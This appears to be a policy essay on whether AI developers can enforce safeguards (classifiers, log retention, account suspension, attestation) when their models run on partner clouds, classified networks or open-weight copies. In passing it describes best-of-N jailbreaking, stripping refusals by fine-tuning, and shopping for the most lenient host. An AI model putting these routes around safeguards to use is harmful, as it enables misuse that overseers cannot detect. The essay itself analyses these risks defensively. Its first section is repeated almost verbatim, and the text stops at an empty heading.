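# Whether AI developers can keep enforcing safety on models that run on other people's hardware

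## What a developer controls when a model runs on someone else's computers

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training the leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. To run a model, a computer uses the weights to calculate an answer to a request. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can do this. The firm that trained the model is its developer, and whoever runs it and answers the requests is its host.

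When somebody types a question into the Claude app, developer and host are the same company, Anthropic. Often they are not, and much of the safety machinery that AI companies describe presupposes that they are. How much of it survives a change of host depends on the arrangement, and there are six main ones:

- The developer runs the model and sells access through an API, a connection that carries requests in and answers out without handing over the weights.
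- Another company's cloud, such as Amazon's or Google's, hosts the model and sells access to it.
- The developer delivers the model to a customer's closed network, possibly an air-gapped one with no link to the internet or the supplier; Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks is the case to watch.
- The developer publishes the weights, and strangers download and run them (an open-weight model).
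- The developer ships the weights in encrypted form to a customer's premises, inside hardware that should run the model without revealing it to the machine's owner.
- The model sits on a phone, where the phone's maker controls the operating system and usually the app store.

### The layers of protection

Bengio and colleagues separate safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from safeguards that operate around the model while it runs. Developers create the first kind during training. They filter dangerous material out of the training data, then fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of refusals and on human or automated ratings of its answers. The resulting behavior is present in every copy of the model, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to remove it. This is a serious weakness once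 outsiders hold the weights, because they can do that fine-tuning themselves.

A classifier is a separate program that scores requests or answers for harm. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several of them running on the same conversation at once. A linear probe is a kind of classifier that needs less compute. It reads the intermediate numbers that the model computes while producing an answer, which only the party running the model can access. None of these classifiers is part of the model's weights, so someone who receives only the weights doesn't get them.

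The developer also sets the terms of the contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to direct customers and to those who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers, and it allows Anthropic to warn users or to throttle, suspend or terminate their access. A request that the classifiers block doesn't necessarily violate the policy, and Anthropic runs programs in which vetted security or biology researchers can apply for looser blocks. A contract binds any customer who signs it, whatever machine the model runs on, but the developer needs technical means to detect a breach or to respond to one without suing.

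### Five means of enforcement

Enforcing safety means seeing how people use the model, blocking particular uses, updating the safeguards, withdrawing access, and checking that no one has altered the model or its safeguards.

To detect misuse, a developer needs logs that are kept for some time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each attempt might look insignificant on its own. For this reason, Anthropic has required since June 2026 that prompts and outputs for its most capable class of models be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them.

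Regulated customers disliked this, and the compromises that followed divide monitoring between the developer and the customer. Under Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search them, and the alerts go to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar design in which OpenAI receives only each alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Neither announcement gives a detection rate. Anthropic's version seems well suited to a bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee. It offers less protection against misuse by the customer itself, since the customer's own staff receive the alerts.

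Blocking requires a program that sits between the model and the user and can withhold the model's answers. That program must run on the host's machines or on another machine that every request passes through.

To update a deployed system, a developer must be able to replace the running weights, classifier or system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text). Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that anyone installs it.

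A developer can withdraw access to a model on someone else's computers only if the running system depends on something the developer controls, such as an account, a licence key that expires, or a server that must respond before the model will start. Without such a dependency, the model keeps working as before even if the contract is cancelled. Developers routinely withdraw access on their own services. Banned users filed about 52,000 appeals with Anthropic in the second half of 2025, and about 1,700 of them succeeded.

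A developer can easily check what is running on its own machines, but checking is harder on someone else's. A host could swap in different weights or switch off a classifier and still report that nothing had changed. The main technical remedy is attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating which software it is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern models in use, estimates that attested answers from commercial AI services are roughly two to three years of integration work away. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer are further off, because generating one for a frontier model still takes far too much computing.

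### One harmful request

Suppose a small software firm has built a coding assistant on Anthropic's API, and one of its users asks for working ransomware.

The software firm can act first by requiring users to register, filtering their prompts and suspending repeat offenders. It can also attach a scrambled identifier for each user to the requests it passes on. Anthropic makes this optional but says it helps pinpoint violations. Without the identifier, Anthropic can see which business account broke the rules but has to ask the firm which user was responsible.

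Next the request reaches Anthropic's servers, which reject it if the account is suspended. Classifiers then score the prompt. If they detect an attempt to produce malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from replying at all. If the model does reply, the training in Claude's weights should produce a refusal. If clever wording gets around that training, classifiers on the output may still detect the malware.

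The developer can also keep a record of the request. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, but keeps them longer where it needs them to enforce its policy. It retains the text of flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. It keeps classifier results even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. Investigators can look for the same pattern across accounts and close the ones involved, and the developer can use the flagged material to guide the next round of training.

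Anthropic is every party in that story except the software firm. The next case uses an exact copy of the weights and the same request, but another party owns and operates the machines.

| Step | Developer's own service | Same weights, another party's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the account | Developer checks it and can refuse | Host decides who gets in |
| Screen the prompt and the answer | Developer's classifiers | Works only if the host has classifiers and leaves them on |
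| Refuse | Trained-in safeguards | The same, until somebody retrains the weights |
| Keep and study logs | Developer | Host, if anyone; the developer sees what the host sends |
| Close the account | Developer | Host; the developer can only put pressure on the host |
| Repair the safeguards | Developer replaces them | Host installs the repair, or doesn't |
| Confirm that everything is in place | Developer inspects its own machines | Developer takes the host's word or relies on attestation |

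The model's refusal of harmful requests is the only safeguard that still works unchanged when the model runs on someone else's computers. It offers some protection because, as Bengio and colleagues note, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But a determined person who has the weights can remove it, and without logs the developer would not know.

A developer's ability to enforce safety depends on who runs the serving software and whether that operator is willing to cooperate, more than on who owns the hardware. A developer can rent machines and still operate the service on them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the party processing customers' data on one version of Claude sold through Amazon, and Amazon as that party on another. Most of the safeguards in the right-hand column can work nearly as well as before if the host turns on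 the classifiers, forwards the alerts and installs the updates, but they mostly can't if the host is unwilling.

Ansari's survey reaches a similar conclusion. Fifteen of its twenty mechanisms rest on technology that major providers already sell, but their readiness depends on a cooperative host and users of low to medium skill. The survey rates none of the twenty as adequate against a host with the resources of a state. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, based on vendors' documents and published research. A second rater re-scored the readiness of only seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, so I would not rely on any single rating.

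## What a developer controls when a model runs on someone else's computers

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training the leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. To run a model, a computer takes a request and uses the weights to calculate an answer. Anyone with a usable copy of the model and enough computing power can do this. The firm that trained the model is its developer, and whoever runs it and answers the requests is its host.

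When somebody types a question into the Claude app, developer and host are the same company, Anthropic. Often they are not, and much of the safety machinery that AI companies describe presupposes that they are. How much of it survives a change of host depends on the arrangement, and there are six main ones:

- The developer runs the model and sells access through an API, a connection that carries requests in and answers out without handing over the weights.
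- Another company's cloud, such as Amazon's or Google's, hosts the model and sells access to it.
- The developer delivers the model to a customer's closed network, possibly an air-gapped one with no link to the internet or the supplier. Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks is the prominent case.
- The developer publishes the weights, and strangers download and run them (an open-weight model).
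- The developer ships encrypted weights to a customer's premises, inside hardware that should run the model without revealing it to the machine's owner.
- The model sits on a phone, where the phone's maker controls the operating system and usually the app store.

### The layers of protection

Bengio and colleagues distinguish safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from safeguards that operate around the model while it runs. To build in the first kind, developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, then fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of refusals and on human or automated ratings of its answers. Every copy of the model has the resulting habits, but they are shallow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to remove them, which matters a great deal once outsiders hold the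 weights.

A classifier is a separate program that scores requests or answers for harm. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each set up to detect one type of violation, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several of them monitoring the same conversation at once. A linear probe is a kind of classifier that takes less computation and reads the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Only the party running the model can access those numbers. None of these classifiers is part of the weights, so someone who receives only the weights does not get them.

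A developer also sets the terms of use by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers direct customers and those who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers, and it lets Anthropic warn, throttle, suspend or terminate them. The classifiers may block an answer even when the user hasn't violated the policy, and Anthropic runs programs in which security and life-science users can apply for adjusted safeguards. A contract binds any customer who accepts it, whatever machine the model runs on, but the developer needs technical means to detect a breach or to respond to one without a lawsuit.

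### Five means of enforcement

Developers enforce safety by monitoring how people use the model, blocking particular uses, updating the safeguards, withdrawing access, and checking that no one has altered the model or its safeguards.

To detect misuse, a developer needs logs that are kept for some time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Each attempt might look harmless on its own. In June 2026 Anthropic therefore began to require 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs for its most capable class of models, on every platform that offers them.

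Many regulated customers found this hard to accept, and the compromises that followed split monitoring between the developer and the customer. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search them, and the customer's staff receive the alerts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar design in which OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Neither announcement gives a detection rate. The Anthropic version seems well suited to a bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee. It offers less protection when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer receives the alerts.

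To block an answer, a program must be able to intercept it before it reaches the user. That program has to run on the host's machines or on another machine that every request must pass through.

To update a system, a developer must be able to replace the running weights, classifier or system prompt (standing instructions that accompany the user's text). Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that anyone will install it.

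A developer can withdraw access to a model only if the running system depends on something the developer can cut off, such as an account, a licence key that expires, or a server that has to respond before the model will start. If the system needs nothing from the developer, the model keeps working after the contract is cancelled. Developers routinely withdraw access on their own services. Anthropic counted about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans.

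A developer can easily check what is running on its own machines, but checking is harder on someone else's. A host could swap in different weights or switch off a classifier and still report that nothing had changed. The main technical way to detect this is attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating which software it is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern models in use, estimates that the big commercial AI services need roughly two to three years of integration work before they can provide attested answers.

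### One harmful request

Suppose a small software firm has built a coding assistant on Anthropic's API, and one of its users asks for working ransomware.

The software firm can act first by requiring users to register, filtering their prompts and suspending repeat offenders. It can also attach a scrambled identifier for each user to the requests it passes on. Anthropic doesn't require this identifier but says it helps pinpoint violations. Without it, Anthropic can see which business account broke the rules but has to ask the firm which user was responsible.

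Next the request reaches Anthropic's servers, which reject it if the account is suspended. Classifiers then score the prompt. If they detect an attempt to produce malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, block the reply entirely. If the model does process the request, its trained weights should produce a refusal. If clever wording gets around that training, classifiers on the output may still detect the malware.

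The developer can also keep records of requests. By default, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, but it keeps them longer where it needs them to enforce its policy. It keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. Even under a zero-retention agreement, it keeps the classifier results. Investigators can look for the same pattern across accounts and close those involved in misuse, and the developer can use what they learn in the next round of training.

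In that story, Anthropic fills every role except those of the software firm and its user. The same request could instead go to an exact copy of the weights on machines that another party owns and operates.

| Step | Developer's own service | Same weights, another party's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the account | Developer checks it and can refuse | Host decides who gets in |
| Screen the prompt and the answer | Developer's classifiers | Works only if the host has classifiers and leaves them on |
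| Refuse | Trained-in safeguards | The same, until somebody retrains the weights |
| Keep and study logs | Developer | Host, if anyone; the developer sees what the host lets it see |
| Close the account | Developer | Host; the developer can only put pressure on the host |
| Repair the safeguards | Developer replaces them | Host installs the repair, or doesn't |
| Confirm that everything is in place | Developer inspects its own machines | Developer takes the host's word or relies on attestation |

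When a model runs on someone else's computers, its refusal is the only safety step that carries over intact. The refusal still helps because, as Bengio and colleagues note, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But a determined holder of the weights can remove it, and without logs the developer may never learn that anyone did.

A developer's control depends on who runs the serving software, and whether that operator wants to cooperate, more than on who owns the hardware. A developer can rent machines and still operate the service on them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the party processing customers' data for one version of Claude sold through Amazon, and Amazon as the party processing it for another. If the host is willing, most of what the right-hand column lists can work nearly as well as before.

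Ansari's survey supports the same conclusion. Fifteen of its twenty mechanisms rest on technology that major providers already have in production, but that readiness assumes a cooperative host and users of low to medium skill. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a host with the resources of a state. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, based on vendors' documents and published research. A second rater re-scored the readiness of only seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, so any single rating is weak evidence. The general pattern is easier to believe because it follows from the programs running on the host's computers.

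Open-weight release is the extreme case, in which the developer has no particular host to persuade. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, examine what a developer can do when it hosts a model (monitor, limit, revoke, update, investigate, discontinue) and conclude that it can no longer do any of these for a copy that someone has downloaded.

### Structured access

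*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is the standard source for the case for keeping models on the developer's side of an API. Shevlane wrote it when the leading example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers could use while OpenAI kept the weights. Researchers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which code and models to release and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this framing too narrow because a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that a developer can let others use without releasing the weights.

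Withholding pieces of the file works badly. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot built by Microsoft researchers. They were worried about its offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and could use the full model.

Structured access combines use controls, which determine who may use a model and for what, with controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls do little if users can delete them, so the developer also has to stop users from altering the model or building their own version. Keeping the weights on a server largely prevents both.

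Shevlane wrote that developers could in principle build safeguards into models that run on users' hardware, and the chapter lists some methods from the research of the time. One adds extra weights that don't affect the model's performance unless someone tampers with them, in which case performance changes drastically. Another trains the model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key. Even so, Shevlane called local deployment an "uphill struggle", because people have so much freedom with software on their own computers and the developer can't directly watch them. Some developers would have to try anyway, such as the makers of self-driving cars, which can't rely on a connection.

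Earlier locks were largely designed for models whose weights never change after delivery. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes a lock that authorized users can keep in place while they update the model, which is a real improvement for customers who fine-tune regularly. But the key controls only who can run the model, and doesn't let the developer see what those users ask it to do.

Shevlane answers the objection that structured access leaves AI companies deciding who may do what by arguing that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that open release lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. The chapter also suggests a central hub that would host models for developers without the infrastructure, with its own experts deciding who gets which capabilities. Under this 2022 proposal, the developer and the host would already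 be different parties, and the host would have control.

### Quality, security and safety

People debating who should host a model tend to conflate quality, security and safety. Quality is whether the model works as advertised. For example, a host might compress the weights to save money, and customers would then get worse answers from a model with the same name. Security is whether someone can steal the weights or access to them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Safety here means whether the model can do harm, either through its users or by malfunctioning.

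An arrangement can protect a model's weights without giving the developer control over how the model is used. Hardware that hides the weights from a customer does not by itself restrict what the customer asks the model to do. A closed military network may protect the weights well from outside thieves but prevent the developer from seeing any requests. The customer may also disagree with the developer about what counts as harm. Anthropic's policy allows contracts that tailor restrictions to certain government customers if Anthropic judges the terms and safeguards adequate. If such a customer then breaks the terms, network security doesn't help Anthropic, which needs a way to find out and something it can still switch off.

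## Models sold through another company's cloud

Companies can buy Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through a cloud provider instead of directly from the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside the storage and databases their customers already rent. Large firms often like this because adding a new supplier to handle sensitive data requires new contracts and audits. Anthropic's customers have told it that they would also have to notify all of their own clients.

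The three clouds have quite different arrangements with the developers. The terms for the strongest models changed more than once during 2026, so any description of those terms from before the summer is probably wrong.

### Who operates the service

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells Claude in two ways. One is through Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, where AWS runs everything. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts owned by the Bedrock team, with one account per developer in each region. The developer can't enter those accounts, so it can't read the logs or the prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that the company's staff can't access the machines that run the model.

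The other product has a similar name, Claude Platform on AWS. AWS handles login and billing, while Anthropic operates the service and processes the data under its own terms. New features usually arrive there the day Anthropic releases them, whereas Bedrock follows Amazon's schedule, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to customers who need certain US government security certifications or want AWS to be the only company processing their data.

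Google Cloud has the same split. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes one version managed by Anthropic and another managed by Google, and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* names Google as the operator of the second.

Microsoft's cloud is Azure, and the company sells AI models through Microsoft Foundry. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic, not Microsoft, operates Claude there, whether on Azure's machines or its own. Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos series, run only on its own infrastructure. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself, and they don't connect to anything OpenAI operates.

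A bank that buys Claude Fable 5.1 through Foundry is using Anthropic's service, but Microsoft bills it. If the bank buys the same model on Bedrock, Anthropic can't see what the bank does with it.

### Who keeps the prompts and who reads them

Until June 2026, Bedrock's main attraction was that model developers learned little about how customers used their models. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a system of automated classifiers that worked without human review or stored prompts. AWS might share classifier metrics with a developer, but never the text being classified.

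Claude Fable 5 broke with this practice. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic sells only to vetted customers, and adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied to both. Before calling either model on Bedrock, a customer had to turn on a setting called provider_data_share, and AWS warned that the data would then leave its security boundary for 30 days' storage and human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the data had stayed inside that boundary for every earlier model. AWS's warning is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's help pages, which told Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS".

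Customers were unhappy. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that a single account-wide command could give Anthropic a company's prompts before the company's security team knew about the feature. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to a press report cited in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

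AWS no longer shares the data with Anthropic. Under the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated detection over it. AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the developer requires this human review as a condition of AWS offering the model. In effect, Anthropic has handed this part of its investigations to Amazon. AWS changed nothing for Claude models released before Fable 5, and it doesn't retain their traffic.

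Fable 5 on Bedrock comes with classifiers that block dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology, and AWS warns customers to expect noticeably more refusals than from earlier Claude models. The classifiers should stop the ransomware request from the previous section much as they would on Anthropic's own service. If they miss it, AWS's detection may flag it later, and an AWS employee may read it. AWS can then email the account's owner with questions, and it can suspend the account if the owner breaks the rules or doesn't answer. Anthropic may never hear about the request or how AWS handled it.

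That is a loss because Anthropic's argument for keeping logs was that the worst misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. An attacker who splits the work between Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API leaves records of it with different companies. AWS can connect the activity on Bedrock, but its terms don't describe any way to link it to activity on the other platforms.

Anthropic keeps some control over access. It decides which Bedrock customers may use Claude with zero retention. Customers need its additional approval for quotas above 5 million input tokens (word fragments) per minute, and Mythos requires verification. These checks happen before any misuse, so they help less against a customer that looked respectable when it applied.

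Google lets the developer see more. It puts the strongest models from other developers in a category called Advanced AI, which covers every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for these models and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Both Google and the developer scan the logs with automated tools, Google's employees may read flagged prompts, and Google can suspend the customer. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the customer must also agree to share the data with Anthropic.

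Google's terms for its own restricted model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), are less strict. Google may log prompts for up to 30 days, but inside the customer's environment, and it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review by default. It is not obvious why a model built to be permissive about cybersecurity should need less human review than Claude Fable.

On Foundry, Anthropic's safety systems flag content and Anthropic reviews it. If the customer chooses the Azure-hosted option, the flagged text stays on Azure storage, but classifier scores go to Anthropic's systems. Some customers find even this unacceptable. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit comment from a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, forbids the use of Claude through Foundry. A single comment is weak evidence, but it fits what other regulated firms told Anthropic.

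OpenAI's models on Azure have the longest-established opt-out from data storage and human review. Microsoft filters prompts and answers as they pass, and a separate monitoring system selects samples of suspicious traffic for review by other AI models and, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. OpenAI doesn't receive this traffic. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, writes in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that the data is stored for up to 30 days. Large "managed" customers can apply to opt out of both storage and human review. Automated review may continue, and if it detects severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can throttle or suspend the customer, or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft concedes that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

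The table gives the terms for each developer's strongest models, except where it mentions others.

| Route | Operator, who holds the weights | What is stored | Who runs the classifiers | Does the developer see flagged text? | Who can suspend a customer | Opt-out for large customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | All Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic, up to 30 days, by AWS | AWS, including blocking classifiers supplied with the model | No | AWS | Yes, if Anthropic agrees |
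| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, on AWS infrastructure | All traffic, 30 days, by Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic | Through Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic | Sharing required for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; unclear for later versions | Google | Yes, if Anthropic agrees |
| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic | All traffic, 30 days, by Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | Not stated; Anthropic runs the service | Through Anthropic |
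| OpenAI on Azure | Microsoft | Flagged samples, up to 30 days | Microsoft | No | Microsoft | Managed customers apply to Microsoft |
| OpenAI on Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | No | AWS | Eligible customers apply to AWS |
| OpenAI on Google Cloud | Not stated | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google and OpenAI | Not stated | Google | Yes, if OpenAI agrees |

The strongest models carry stricter terms on some clouds. Google logs everything sent to GPT-6 Astra. AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, and Amazon advertises that customers needn't share any data with OpenAI. On Azure, customers must meet stricter criteria to turn off monitoring for some advanced models, but Microsoft doesn't list which ones. Microsoft first released GPT-6 Astra through its own limited-access program. Someone planning to misuse Astra could compare the three clouds' terms and choose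 the most lenient.

AWS sells Claude Fable 5.2, but its list of models with mandatory retention stops at Fable 5.1. Anthropic's rule covers the whole class of models, so the same terms probably apply to Fable 5.2, but AWS doesn't confirm this. Google doesn't say whether a developer can enter the machines that hold its weights. None of the three clouds states in these terms how much abuse its monitoring catches or how many customers it has suspended.

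In September 2026 Anthropic announced the scheme in which customers keep their own logs, and it promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the scheme was ready. On Bedrock this exemption runs until December 31, 2026. Anthropic has therefore accepted that for several months nobody will store these customers' traffic and look for patterns across it. Most of these customers are banks and other regulated firms, so the risk from their own staff may be low, but someone who stole their passwords could also misuse the models.

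### Three faults on three kinds of chip

Hosting a model in several places also makes it harder to keep its quality constant. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own software. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic explained why many users had complained in August and early September that Claude had become worse.

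The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It began on August 5 and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the problem much worse, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again. The problem was much smaller on partner clouds, where the share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

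The other two faults started on August 25 and affected only Anthropic's own service. A bad configuration on the TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other fault appeared when a change in how Claude picks its next word exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that turns the model's calculations into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes dropped the most likely word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for some requests to two other models. It did not say what share of requests either fault affected.

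Anthropic took weeks to find the three faults for several reasons. Its standard tests didn't show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random and inconsistent. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't reported, which contained the evidence.

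Customers of Anthropic's own service had the most trouble in this episode, so it does not show that partner clouds make models worse. But Anthropic struggled to diagnose faults even on systems it ran itself, where it could look at some conversations. It can see none on Bedrock, and would depend on AWS or on customers' complaints if a fault arose there. Repairs can also arrive later on partner clouds. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, and the correction reached Google Cloud by September 16 and Bedrock by September 18.

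### Stolen keys and copied weights

The best-documented security failure on a partner cloud involved stolen customer keys, the secret codes that identify a paying account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft reported in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) that the group used the keys to get into customers' Azure OpenAI accounts, then resold the access to people who wanted to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft cut off the access and obtained a court order that let it seize a website central to the operation. It later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

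Microsoft could do this because, as the host, it had the account records, could cancel keys, and could sue as the injured party. OpenAI had trained the model but could not see the prompts. Separating the developer from the host did little harm in this case because the host was competent and motivated. A less attentive host might not have stopped the thieves, particularly since the victims were paying the bills.

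Stolen keys are the strongest argument against generous opt-outs from data retention. If a thief uses the key of a customer with zero retention, the thief's traffic isn't retained either. Anthropic says several recent cases of attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior.

Press reports in April 2026 described unauthorised access, through a vendor, to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and tightly restricted model. If the reports are right, the weak point was again a third party with legitimate access.

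Theft of the weights would be a much bigger loss than theft of access, because nobody can revoke a copied file. To answer a request, a chip needs the weights in a form it can compute with, so whoever controls the machines, the software and the building could, at least in principle, copy them. This includes Microsoft when Anthropic operates Claude on Azure, because Microsoft still owns the hardware.

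AWS says Bedrock has "zero operator access", meaning that AWS employees shouldn't be able to read what customers send, apart from the abuse reviews described above. AWS's head of security also advertises strong protection for model weights in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. These measures may be excellent, but the developer mostly has to trust AWS's description of them unless it can use confidential computing, in which the hardware hides data from the machine's owner.

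A cloud company itself seems unlikely to steal a model, since other developers would stop supplying it and it would face enormous lawsuits. Those consequences wouldn't deter a bribed employee or a foreign intelligence service. Each additional host gives attackers more employees and buildings to target, although a big cloud company may also be better at security than a young AI developer. A cloud company can also cut off a developer that competes with it, because it owns the machines, but that is mainly a question for competition law.

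### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare recounts the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

AWS later announced that Bedrock's customers would get Fable 5 back, so they had lost it too. AWS must have helped cut them off, because it runs the service and Anthropic can't enter the accounts that hold the models. Cutting off the Google-managed version would also have required Google's help. On Foundry, Fable and Mythos run on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so Anthropic could stop serving them itself.

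This shows that a developer can pull a model from a partner's cloud when the partner cooperates, but not what happens when the partner objects. AWS is an American company and had strong reasons to obey American export controls. If Anthropic had decided for its own reasons to withdraw a model that was earning AWS a lot of money, the outcome would have depended on their contract. A host can also revoke customers' access without deleting its copy of the weights.

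The models' return is more encouraging. Fable 5 came back to Bedrock with stronger guardrails, which AWS's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had helped Anthropic improve. When the guardrails detect a forbidden request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also published commitments on how it would respond to reported weaknesses. The two companies withdrew the model and restored it with better safeguards in nineteen days, and customers didn't have to install anything. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 as an open-weight model, existing copies would have kept running throughout, with the old safeguards or with none.

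Firms that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it for almost three weeks because of a dispute they had no part in. The government didn't need to approach each firm, because it could act through the developer and its cloud hosts. A developer that keeps the power to switch off a model everywhere can also be ordered to use that power, whether or not it thinks this makes anyone safer.

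## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

Anthropic cannot switch off the copies of Claude that run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Outsiders can normally only guess at such facts, because militaries and their suppliers have little reason to publish them. But in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over Claude in two federal courts, and both courts had to consider what a developer can do to a model after handing it over.

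Judge Rita Lin gave the fullest account on August 27, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her technical findings come largely from sworn declarations by two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in making the company look powerless. But the government knew the networks and had a strong incentive to contradict the executives, yet produced no evidence against their claims. The findings are therefore probably right, although an independent inspection would be better evidence.

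### The two prohibited uses

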